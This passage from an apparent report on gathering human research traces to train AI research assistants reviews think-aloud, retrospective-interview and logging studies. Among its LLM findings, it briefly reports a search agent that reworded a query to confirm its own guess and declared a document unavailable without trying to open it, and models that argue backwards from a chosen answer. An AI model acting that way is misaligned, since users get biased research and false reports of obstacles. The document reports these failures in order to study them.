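In their last experiment, Schooler and colleagues warned some students that they might get stuck in one way of looking at a problem and told them to try another if they did. Students who got this hint and thought aloud still did 22 points worse than the silent group on insight problems, and now also did 29 points worse on step-by-step problems. The researchers think the hint made people search their memories for something they had missed, which is the kind of thinking that talking disrupts. Telling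 demonstrators to think aloud while watching for what others overlook might have the same effect.

### Language models that reason first

A model trained on explained traces will learn to explain before it acts. Thinking in words makes people worse at some tasks, so it matters whether reasoning first also makes models worse at them. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on six such tasks, with and without a chain of thought.

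Reasoning first clearly reduced performance on three tasks. When GPT-4o judged whether a string of letters fitted the hidden pattern in 15 examples, its accuracy fell from 87.5 per cent to 64.4 per cent if it reasoned first. All six models tested on face recognition did worse, although the drop for one could have been chance. The third task was a version of the category task with exceptions, in which models learned labels for ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes without reasoning and 12.5 with it. With reasoning, it usually stuck at about eight correct answers, the score it would get by using only the one feature. Reasoning no longer hurt performance when Liu and colleagues explicitly told models to match the licence plates.

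Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Reasoning improved GPT-4o's score at spotting logical contradictions by more than 40 points on two sets of problems. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, and it made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. Liu and colleagues suggest that people do badly on the apartment task because they can't hold all the features in memory, whereas a model has the whole list in its input. On this view, models share human weaknesses that come from putting things into words, but not those that come from limited memory.

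Newer models have replaced all of these, and it is harder to compare their answers with and without reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out some reasoning even when told to give only the answer. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, gave long answers to 79 per cent of a set of mathematics questions despite that instruction, with its reasoning mode off. A chain of thought raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over those answers, but by 16.0 points over answers the researchers cut off after a few words. Three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off in their flagship models. A test that finds no effect of reasoning may have compared some reasoning with more reasoning, much as Chi's comparison group may have been explaining silently.

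In some results from 2025 and 2026, reasoning still lowers performance, but the effect varies by model and task. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, had models infer the hidden rules of games from examples of play. On one unusual chess rule, models such as GPT-4o scored 55 to 65 per cent, while reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, scored under 25 per cent. But the study compared different models, and three of the four reasoning models were fairly small, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

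Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a fairer test. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this on tasks about the letters in words. Given one example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. In *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was sometimes right. Reasoning doesn't seem to hurt ordinary arithmetic. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high as reasoning got longer, and finding losses required specially built tasks.

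Models can also do something like searching for a defensible answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models tested on reasoning about other people's beliefs often started from one of the answer options and worked backwards to justify it. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models 15 word-association tests, one of which asked them to pair words about careers or families with men's or women's names. On a scale where 1 means fully stereotyped and 0 means balanced, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18 but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Reasoning did not weaken associations that carry no social stigma, such as the negative connotations of the word "cause". One interpretation is that reasoning changed answers only where the first answer would have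 been embarrassing to defend.

Two studies involve tasks closer to research. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples of a search agent that did worse when it reasoned first. In one, it replaced a neutral query with one aimed at confirming its own guess. In another, it concluded that a document was unavailable without trying to open it. The examples don't show how often such failures happen. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B had to judge sources, and those with specious numbers influenced them almost exactly as much as those with a plausible methodology, whether or not the models reasoned first. Developers who hope that explained demonstrations will make an assistant more sceptical of sources should test for that directly.

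### Which steps to ask about

None of the experiments on people in this section recorded anyone doing research on the web. The table is therefore inferred from other tasks, and anyone collecting data should treat each row as a guess to check against a group that works without explaining its reasoning.

| Research step | Likely effect of asking for reasons | Inferred from |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a passage means | Better | Pupils who explained a text sentence by sentence |
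| Checking a calculation or an argument | Better | Learners who found gaps in their understanding by explaining |
| Planning a search | Better, or no change | More careful thinking by people who expected to answer for a decision |
| Deciding at a glance which page to open | Worse, if the person's instincts are good | Jams, courses and faces |
| Finding a new approach when stuck | Worse, or only slower | Insight problems, with mixed later results |
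| Noticing the study that doesn't fit | Worse | Categories with exceptions |

Joan's ten minutes include most of these steps, sometimes within a few seconds of each other, so nobody could start and stop asking for explanations to suit each one. A collector can instead ask at natural breaks, such as when Joan finishes reading a review. "Explain what this review found" works better there than "Why did you open it?" Explaining the finding gives her a chance to notice that twelve successes in 23 trials is not a coin toss, though she might just give a more polished version of the mistake.

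Even a question asked during a break can affect a participant's earlier work if she knows it is coming. In the first insight experiment, students who knew they would have to write about their strategies had solved 15.3 per cent of the problems before the interruption, against 21.7 per cent for the crossword group. That difference could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment. It would be safer to have some people explain their work and others only think aloud, and to label the two sets of traces. Without the labels, a developer could not tell which pages people had opened partly to have something to say.

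## Thinking aloud while searching and judging sources

The experiments described so far mostly used puzzles, jams and short texts. Someone researching a question on the web has to choose search terms, decide which results to open, judge whether to believe what they find and know when to stop. Researchers have recorded people thinking aloud while doing all of this. The recordings explain choices that would otherwise be hard to interpret, but being recorded may change how people search.

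### What fact-checkers do differently

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge websites about social and political questions. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact-checkers, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University. They thought aloud as they worked on the live web, where they could visit any site they liked.

In one task, participants compared two articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website looks just as official as the Academy's.

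Another task used minimumwage.com, a site with an article arguing that higher wages lead to job losses. The site lists a non-profit research institute as its owner, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels set up both the site and the institute. Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site. Anyone who had not found the institute by then got a hint and three more minutes. In the last task, participants had to find out who paid the legal bill for nine California pupils who had sued over teachers' job protection.

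| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for judging the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (two never left) | 100 seconds (nine never left) |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
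| Average time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Average score for that answer and its sources (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact-checkers did well on the first two tasks because they left an unfamiliar page almost immediately to see what other people said about it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, since the reader moves across browser tabs instead of down the page. Most of the historians and students stayed and judged the page by its logo, layout and references. Sixty per cent of the students judged the College the more reliable of the two organisations.

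The fact-checkers were slowest to name the lawsuit's backer because they were choosier about sources. One spent nearly 20 seconds reading the search results before she clicked on anything, and she skipped several sites run by parties to the dispute.

A browsing log would have captured much of this. One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds and typed its name into Google, and anyone reading the log could guess that he wanted to know who these people were. Other departures are ambiguous. On the minimum-wage site, a fact-checker clicked "About" after six seconds to find out who ran it. A student also clicked "About" while looking through at least six of the site's pages and commenting on how each one looked. Another student glanced at the article and then spent two minutes with an interactive map of wage rates. A log would show all three leaving the article, and a model trained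 on it might learn that good researchers leave pages early without learning what information they leave to find.

Speech also helps to interpret the behavior of people who stayed on the page. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the references at the bottom of the College's article, and most of the seven found them reassuring. In a browsing log, they would look like careful readers who had scrolled to the end to check the sources.

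The reasons people gave may not have been entirely spontaneous. One fact-checker began, "My first move to figure out whether something is reliable", which sounds like someone teaching a method. When participants fell silent, the researchers asked questions like "What are you thinking?" They also told participants before each task that they could open new tabs or visit other sites, which may have encouraged people to leave pages. All three groups heard this, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them. But no comparison group worked silently, so it's unclear whether fact-checkers at their own desks would also leave after 32 seconds.

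Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that having researchers watch over people's shoulders is artificial, and that small groups can exaggerate differences. Two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers.

The tasks also suited fact-checkers, who judge sources quickly for a living. One historian trying to find out who funded the lawsuit went straight to the original court document and spent nearly three minutes on it, although it doesn't contain that information. The document might have been a good place to start if he had been writing a history of the case. A developer therefore needs to know what a person was trying to find out to tell whether a demonstration is good.

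Lateral reading seems worth copying, at least for people. Edutopia, an education website, describes a later trial in which half the students had six 50-minute lessons in it while the others had their usual government classes. When researchers tested both groups after three months, the first group's scores had risen by 71 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the others.

### What searchers say it did to them

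Wineburg and McGrew used thinking aloud to find out how people judge websites. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, examined the effect of the method itself. They gave 44 university employees 30 minutes to learn online about the connection between gut microbes and physical and mental health, a topic very close to Joan's, and to take notes. Participants had to "narrate their stream of consciousness", and a moderator in the room said "please keep talking" if they were silent for too long. Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed that thinking aloud had greatly affected their approach, and explained their rating in a few sentences.

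Choi and Arguello found 21 different effects in these answers, 7 negative and 14 positive. Ten people found thinking aloud unfamiliar or unnatural, eight said it divided their attention, and seven said it took extra time. But six said it made them more aware of how they were thinking. Five said it helped them concentrate, five that it made them check whether they had understood something, and five that it made them more deliberate.

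Some of the answers contradict each other. Three people said that speaking broke their concentration, the opposite of what the five had found. One person went off on tangents while thinking aloud, but four said it kept them on track.

Even the positive effects of thinking aloud count as reactivity. One participant wrote that describing their approach "made me second guess why I was doing it that way". Another said that thinking aloud made them consider whether they had enough information before moving on. If they wouldn't have had these thoughts while working silently, their traces make them look more careful than they usually are.

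One participant said that thinking aloud made them choose a path and stick to it, and take the research more seriously so as not to "sound stupid". They also said it distracted them from reading, because they kept wondering whether it was time to speak again. Sticking to a path is a questionable habit to teach an AI research assistant, which should change course when it finds something unexpected.

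Choi and Arguello also measured participants' working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information over a short time. The half with more working memory mentioned negative effects of thinking aloud 22 times and the other half 11 times, though the difference could be due to chance. Choi and Arguello suggest that people with more working memory may already keep track of their progress and understanding silently, so saying it aloud feels redundant. If so, thinking aloud might be most disruptive for some of the strongest researchers, the people a developer would most like to record.

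All of these effects are participants' retrospective reports about themselves. There was no silent control, and participants couldn't know what they would have done in silence. They were also asked whether thinking aloud had "greatly impacted" their approach, which may have encouraged them to look for an effect. The counts include only people who mentioned an effect, and more may have experienced one. Seven people mentioned losing time, for example, but others may have slowed down without noticing or without thinking it worth writing down.

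### Comparisons with people who searched in silence

Kammerer and Gerjets (2013), in *The role of thinking-aloud instructions and prior domain knowledge in information processing*, included a control group that worked silently. They asked 44 students at a German university to advise an overweight friend on whether to try a low-carbohydrate or a low-fat diet. The students had 20 minutes and three prepared pages of search results linking to 30 websites. They could not change the search terms.

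One group received a neutral instruction to say everything that came to mind. The second had to explain their choices by mentioning the criteria they used to select results and assess pages. The third worked in silence. An eye tracker recorded where everyone looked.

| Average per person | Asked for criteria | Neutral thinking aloud | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks on the quality of information or its source | 12.1 | 4.7 | – |
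| Remarks on the structure of a page | 5.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Remarks on whether something was on topic | 6.9 | 4.5 | – |
| How closely their eyes followed the results from top to bottom | 62% | 68% | 81% |
| Share of the 30 websites opened | 47% | 53% | 42% |

People asked for their criteria made more than twice as many remarks about quality. The increase came from students who knew at least a moderate amount about nutrition. Those who knew little rarely mentioned quality under either instruction. Kammerer and Gerjets think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether web users care much about the quality of information or mostly about whether it is on topic. The studies that found more concern about quality had asked people about their criteria.

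A developer who counts remarks about trustworthiness as a sign of good demonstrations could therefore raise the count by changing the instruction. A higher count wouldn't show that people chose better sources, since Kammerer and Gerjets analysed how the students searched, not the advice they settled on. A low count under the neutral instruction doesn't prove that people ignored quality either, because they may have judged it without saying so.

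The students who had to give criteria also moved their eyes around the results more freely, while silent students tended to follow the search engine's order. Neutral thinking aloud seemed to have a similar effect, but the difference from silence was not statistically significant.

The three groups did not differ reliably in how many websites they opened on average, but the pattern depended on how much students knew about nutrition. Among those who knew a lot, students asked for criteria opened more sites than the other two groups. Among those who knew little, students given the neutral instruction opened the most. Kammerer and Gerjets suggest that these beginners felt overwhelmed, didn't know what to say or do, and so clicked on almost everything. They had not predicted this result, and each group had only about 15 people, so it needs repeating. If it is real, even a sound instruction can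 change how a beginner like Joan searches.

Studies of website testing also find that the instruction matters. Companies often ask people to think aloud while using a website so that designers can see where they get stuck. The people running these tests usually follow a relaxed version of the method, in which they also ask about feelings, opinions and reasons. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared the strict and relaxed versions with working in silence. Strict thinking aloud made tasks take longer but otherwise had little or no effect on behaviour. Relaxed thinking aloud also made tasks take longer, and people looked around the screen more, moved more within and between pages, and found the work more demanding. The study had only eight participants, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of strict thinking aloud.

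Choi and Arguello cite two further experiments. McDonald and Petrie (2013) found that thinking aloud could increase mental load and change how people scrolled and moved between web pages. McDonald, McGarry and Willis (2013), in *Thinking-aloud about web navigation*, found changes in which links people followed and how often they completed tasks. According to Choi and Arguello, such effects have typically come from instructions that ask people to do more than think aloud, such as say what they like, dislike or find confusing.

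But asking people to explain themselves doesn't always affect performance, and sometimes improves it. *The Impact of two different think-aloud instructions in a usability test* (Zhao, McDonald and Edwards, 2012) reports no difference in task performance between eight people given a neutral instruction and eight asked for explanations. In a 1992 experiment by Wright and Converse, described by MeasuringU, people who explained themselves while using MS-DOS made fewer errors than a silent group and finished about 43 per cent faster. The gap grew as the tasks got harder. People working at a command line may benefit from stopping to think before they type, whereas someone who clicks on a bad search result can easily go back.

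### Whether people find the right answer

The largest set of comparisons on websites comes from MeasuringU. *Does Thinking Aloud Affect Task Metrics?*, by Sauro and Lewis, combines ten of the firm's randomised studies, in which 423 people each tried one task, such as finding a suitable flight or hotel. Of those who thought aloud, 78 per cent succeeded, compared with 82 per cent of those who worked silently. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the true effect could be anything from about 12 percentage points worse to 4 points better. People who thought aloud also rated the tasks slightly harder and felt slightly less confident that they had succeeded. However, more of them dropped out, so the two remaining groups may not have been quite alike.

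The individual studies disagreed. When people thought aloud, success was 24 points lower in a study of an airline's website but 23 points higher in a study of a hotel search. Sauro and Lewis ran the airline task three times. The first time, people who thought aloud rated it easier than the silent group did, but the next two times they rated it harder. Sauro and Lewis suspected that changing fares and seat availability on the live website might be partly responsible. Each study also had only 12 to 24 people per group, and chance alone can produce large differences between groups of that size. For the same reason, a silent control with 20 people may reveal a drastic change in the work, but a small change will be hard to tell from noise.

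Research often requires more judgement than finding a flight, which has a definite answer. *The impact of thinking aloud on usability inspection* (2020) examined a task slightly closer to research, in which analysts predicted which features of a website would cause trouble for its users. The analysts made more predictions in silence, but a greater share of their predictions were accurate when they thought aloud. They also favoured searching the site systematically when silent, whereas when thinking aloud they more often acted out what a user would try to do. A model trained on the spoken sessions would therefore be trained on a different method as well as different predictions.

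Thinking aloud may also make people worse at reading graphs, another common part of research. *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013) compared people who thought aloud while studying three-variable line graphs with people who studied each graph in silence and explained it once they felt they understood it. Those who thought aloud did significantly worse at interpreting the graphs. If Joan had to interpret a chart of the 23 probiotic trials, it might be better to let her study it in silence and explain it afterwards.

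Time limits and interruptions could also make thinking aloud more disruptive to the work. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, tested both on 32 people solving code-breaking puzzles. A limit of 25 seconds per guess lowered everyone's success but did not increase the effect of thinking aloud. Interruptions were more of a problem, as people thinking aloud took 3.71 seconds to deal with one, compared with 3.38 for the others. The effect of thinking aloud on puzzle solving also depended on whether the interruption was a sound or an on-screen signal. These results may not apply to web research, but turning off notifications during recorded sessions is an easy precaution.

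### The likely signature of a recorded session

A recorded research session is likely to be slower than an ordinary one. The person will probably monitor their own work more, and the trace may look more thorough. The evidence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others, and it depends on what the person is required to say aloud.

| Change | Plain thinking aloud | Asked for reasons, criteria or opinions |
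|---|---|---|
| Slower work | Good evidence from short web tasks; little from long research sessions | Likely, though the MS-DOS experiment found the opposite |
| More self-monitoring | Weak evidence, from people's own accounts | Likely, since the request makes people examine what they are doing |
| Looking around more and opening more pages | Weak evidence, mainly from beginners | Moderate evidence, from small experiments |
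| More talk about the quality of sources | Unknown, since silent people leave no remarks to count | Good evidence for people who know the subject |
| Better or worse answers | No consistent effect | Mixed results that depend on the task |

The least certain question is whether visible thoroughness improves the research. To test this, a collector would have to let people choose their own searches, with and without thinking aloud, and have experts grade the sources they relied on and the answers they wrote. The controlled web studies described here mostly used assigned websites or fixed results pages, and none graded a finished piece of research.

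## Asking for an account afterwards

A collector who wants people to search as they normally would can let them work in silence and ask about the search afterwards. Because the search is already over, talking can't slow it down, and being asked for reasons can't make people look for the page that is easiest to defend. But by then people have forgotten a good deal, and they tend to fill the gaps by guessing what happened.

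The gain from letting people work in silence may also be modest. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined 29 studies of people trying out websites and other software. Those who thought aloud took longer over their tasks, by 0.43 of a standard deviation, but completed about as many as those who worked first and talked afterwards. Working first and talking afterwards often took longer overall. In Peute and colleagues' study of a healthcare system, those who talked afterwards worked for 41 minutes and then talked for another 46, while those who thought aloud finished in 50.

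### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they made a choice, people work out a plausible cause, and this feels to them like remembering.

One of their main examples was an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. The person then usually found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, people said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing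 monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Those who did mention it may have been guessing too. Maier first gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and then the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not.

Nisbett and Wilson ran the experiment on left and right described earlier. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

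Nisbett and Wilson relied on an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows to show where the wrong answers come from. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgement of an applicant.

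| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Likeability | –.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The numbers are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated .98 with the real effects. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports correlated weakly with the real effects and strongly with the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same common beliefs about what influences people.

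Critics have disputed this evidence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought was expected of them. Other researchers reanalysed the job-applicant data with different statistics and found signs that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong.

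They also acknowledged that a person who overlooks one cause may be right about another. In a further experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, here "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But if 10 per cent would have given the target word anyway, about half of the students who gave it did not need the hint, and their stated reasons may have been correct.

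The collector can still check what Joan's interview adds by showing her log to a colleague who has never met her and asking for the likely reason behind each click. If the colleague also writes "a national task force will cover all the trials", the interview has added nothing that a good guesser, or a language model, couldn't have supplied. Nisbett and Wilson similarly proposed crediting people with awareness of a cause only when their reports are more accurate than an observer's.

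People trained in explicit rules are a partial exception. Nisbett and Wilson noted that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can report with some accuracy how they weigh evidence, and suggested that they are remembering what they were taught. A medical librarian might describe her search method accurately for the same reason. The collector would learn her rules, but would need the log to check whether she followed them this time.

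### Asking what, not why

Ericsson and Simon's answer was to ask people what they were attending to, not what their reasons were. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people know what they are attending to. They have no doubt that the professor pictured monkeys, and deny only that the picture was the process that solved the problem.

Both sides would therefore accept "I pictured monkeys" as a plausible record of a thought but distrust "I solved it by thinking of monkeys". Similarly, Joan might mention the leaflet if asked "What went through your mind when you saw these results?", but she is more likely to mention the task force again if asked "Why did you choose that one?"

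Asking people what they were thinking leads them to invent less, but they still forget. Ericsson considered such reports quite accurate for tasks lasting five to ten seconds, but Joan's task took ten minutes. In a study by Russo and colleagues, students forgot most of the early steps of a sum they had just finished.

Forgetting also changes what kind of information is left. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (Kuusela and Paul, 2000) tested both methods on people making decisions. Thinking aloud produced more separate statements and revealed more of the steps between seeing the options and choosing one. Accounts given afterwards contained more statements about the final choice. Training on those accounts would therefore teach a model more about how people defend a conclusion than about how they reach it.

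Hertzum found a similar pattern in tests of software, though the studies disagree. Four of them counted explanations and descriptions of problems. In one, these made up 29 per cent of what people said while thinking aloud and 50 per cent of what they said afterwards. In another, the shares were 14 and 44 per cent. In the other two, the shares during and after the task were nearly the same. Nisbett and Wilson give most reason to doubt the explanations, though a developer looking for text to use as a chain of thought might prefer accounts that contain more of them.

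### Replaying the session

People may remember more if they can watch a replay of what they did. Van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process*, had 26 people find faults in simulated electrical circuits. Each person thought aloud during some tasks, gave an account of others afterwards from memory, and gave an account of others prompted by a replay. The replay showed the task with the person's eye movements, mouse movements and keystrokes laid over it.

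The researchers sorted what people said into four kinds of information. Earlier work, including Taylor and Dionne's *Accessing Problem-Solving Strategy Knowledge* (2000), had led them to expect that accounts given afterwards would contain more about strategies and reasons. The table compares the other two methods with the unaided account.

| Information | Thinking aloud | Account prompted by a replay |
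|---|---|---|
| What the person did | More | More |
| Why, in terms of how circuits work | More | No reliable gain |
| How, meaning strategies and rules of thumb | More | More |
| Remarks on their own thinking | No reliable gain | More |

The unaided account was not the best method on any measure. The replay made up for much of that method's weakness but did not reliably help people recall the principles they had used, perhaps because a moving dot shows where someone looked and not what they knew about circuits. *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) repeated the comparison with 26 students learning from videos and found that the replay drew out the most information of the three methods. Thinking aloud is awkward while listening to a video, and *Uncovering cognitive processes* (Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues, 2008) gave this as one reason for using replays.

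These experiments measured how much people said, and people who say more are not always more accurate. A replay can also help people make up a better explanation. Joan, watching her cursor hover over result 6, might choose it again for a better-sounding reason instead of remembering why she first chose it, much as some of Russo and colleagues' students seem to have redone their sums.

Eye tracking can partly test whether these accounts are accurate. Hertzum describes a study by Guan and colleagues, who compared what people said afterwards with a record of where they had looked. The two matched for 88 per cent of the parts of the screen that people mentioned. Guan and colleagues classed 9 per cent as misstatements and 3 per cent as fabrications, in which people mentioned something they had never looked at. So people can report fairly well what they attended to, but the test doesn't show whether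 they are right about how it affected them. If Joan had looked at the words "task force", her account would match the eye-tracking record even though she invented the reason.

### Researchers describing their own work

Students learn research largely from experienced researchers' descriptions of how they work. David Feldon, who studies how people acquire research skills, suspected that these descriptions might be part of the reason students struggle, although experienced researchers might seem better placed than Joan to say how they work.

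Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, examined how experts and non-experts designed studies and evaluated the results. He identified three strategies, which appeared at different levels of expertise. Some participants started from a strong prediction and interpreted everything in relation to it. Some began with a very complex exploratory design, hoping a pattern would emerge. Others used the simplest designs they could and built up from the results. When participants reported what they had done, they left out at least 48 per cent of their steps.

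In a fuller study, *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010), psychology researchers with varying expertise designed a simulated experiment and analysed the data. Their explanations of how they had solved problems were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent where there was more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or sizing up the situation. That could be partly because people who thought and talked more produced more of both. But if the link is real, the explanations are least reliable for the kind of thinking a developer would most like an assistant to learn.

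Neither finding suggests that seniority solves the problem. Someone who has designed a hundred experiments has probably explained them many times to students and reviewers, and may well give the usual explanation when asked about the next one.

### Krebs's notebooks

A record made during the work doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In 1932 the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out how the liver makes urea. The historian Frederic Holmes later used Krebs's laboratory notebooks to reconstruct in detail how he had done it.

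In the finished cycle, ornithine, an amino acid, combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to form a second substance, which takes up more ammonia to form a third. The third splits into urea and ornithine, and the ornithine can start the cycle again. A textbook can present these reactions in order without mentioning which experiment came first, which ones produced nothing useful or what anyone expected. Dated notes preserve the order of the experiments, so a historian can see which result came just before a change of direction.

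Holmes's history was detailed enough for Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon to write KEKADA, a program that imitates this kind of work, as they acknowledge in *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988). In *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990), they explain that they extracted the program's strategies from traces of scientists' behaviour. The most important strategy is to pay attention to surprises.

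Before each experiment, KEKADA sets a range for the expected result. For slices of liver producing urea in a solution of ornithine and ammonia, the range might be a rate between 2 and 10. A person then types in the actual result. If the rate is 20, the program drops its plans and investigates the surprise. It can change the conditions to see whether the effect gets bigger, leave out one ingredient at a time to find which are necessary, or try related substances to see how general the effect is. When Kulkarni and Simon gave it another of Krebs's problems, in which ornithine unexpectedly produced ammonia in kidney tissue, KEKADA tested other amino acids and concluded that they generally do the same.

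This strategy would be hard to learn from a paper that presents the cycle as if each experiment had been designed to confirm it. The record has to include the surprise and what the scientist did next. Joan's log likewise shows when she turned to the question of funding, which her own account left out.

Even with a scientist's notebooks, people can disagree about what the scientist was thinking. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May were rather critical of KEKADA and proposed a different model of how Krebs discovered the urea cycle, and Simon wrote a reply. Kulkarni and Simon concluded that their program, as it stood, would not make a good experimental scientist. Reproducing the steps of a discovery shows one way somebody could have made it, and there may be others.

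### Conducting the interview

Interviewing people afterwards makes most sense when talking would interfere with the work, for example while they watch a video, interpret a graph or keep figures in their heads. It may also suit people who find thinking aloud unpleasant. Van Gog (2006), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples*, compared the five most and five least expert participants in the circuit experiment. The less expert ones seemed to dislike thinking aloud and prefer the replay.

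The collector should interview the person straight after the session, before they learn whether their answer was right or write it up for somebody else. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed. Hertzum cites an experiment in which a 24-hour delay did not affect how long people talked or how useful designers found their remarks. This doesn't rule out stereotyping, because a stereotyped account can still be long and useful to a designer.

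Interviewing people after every task would keep the gap between task and interview shortest, but it can disturb the tasks that follow. In an experiment by Willis and McDonald, which Hertzum also describes, people questioned after each task worked more slowly and made more errors than people questioned once at the end. They also gave more explanations, perhaps because they had learned what the interviewer was going to ask. It is safer to keep sessions short and hold one interview after each.

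For the interview itself, a workable procedure would be:

1. Ask for an unaided account first, and record it separately. It shows what the person remembers before the replay can suggest anything.
2. Play back the screen with the cursor, clicks and typed queries. Eye movements are optional, since studies disagree on whether they help more than an ordinary video.
3. Pause at points chosen in advance, such as every new query and every page left within ten seconds. An interviewer who pauses only at odd choices tells the person which choices need defending.
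4. Ask "What do you remember thinking here?" and accept "nothing" as an answer.
5. Stop if the person is distressed. Franz and colleagues ended three of five such sessions with frail older people, who found it stressful to watch their own mistakes.

The collector should record two times for each remark, the moment it describes and the moment the person said it. Otherwise somebody preparing the data could place Joan's explanation just before her click at 14:02:38, where it would look like a thought that led to the click. If a remark contradicts the log, the collector should keep both and mark the conflict, because correcting the remark would hide evidence that the person's memory is unreliable.

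Developers should not label finished solutions, including those written specially for training, or published papers as "reasoning" or "thought process", because writers arrange the steps in these texts to convince or teach a reader. Such texts can be excellent examples of how to present an argument, and developers can use them for that under an accurate label, such as "written solution".

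## Recording searches, clicks and keystrokes

Software can log the browsing of thousands of people for months without requiring them to talk through their work or recall it later, so browsing logs are usually the cheapest traces a developer can collect. But logs don't record people's reasons, and people who know they are being recorded may search differently.

### Where the recorder runs

A log of Joan's ten minutes could come from the search engine, her browser, or a program that records everything on her computer.

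| Recorder | What it keeps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On the search engine's servers | Queries, clicks on results, times | Almost everything she does after leaving the results page |
| In her browser | Each page she loads, the window it is in, the time | Notes she takes in another program |
| On her whole computer | Keystrokes (including text she deletes), pointer movements, images of the screen | Her thoughts, her phone, and anything she writes on paper |

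A search engine's own log misses more of what people do online than the other kinds of log do. *Query Logs Alone are not Enough* (Grimes, Tang and Russell, 2007) cites an estimate that people spend only about 20 per cent of their online time searching, so such a log would leave out at least 80 per cent of their online activity.

A browser recorder may still not save the contents of the pages. To protect privacy, White and Drucker (2007), in *Investigating Behavioral Variability in Web Search*, stored only the address of each page. That was enough for their study, but a developer also needs the text that was on the screen, because websites change. A model trained on a later version of a page would learn to make Joan's click in response to a version she never saw.

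### Three explanations for one log

Suppose Joan goes back to her subject the next day to find out whether probiotics help with anxiety. Her browser records this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | query "probiotics anxiety" |
| 10:14:19 | click, result 2 |
| 10:18:31 | back |
| 10:18:36 | click, result 5 |
| 10:18:44 | back |
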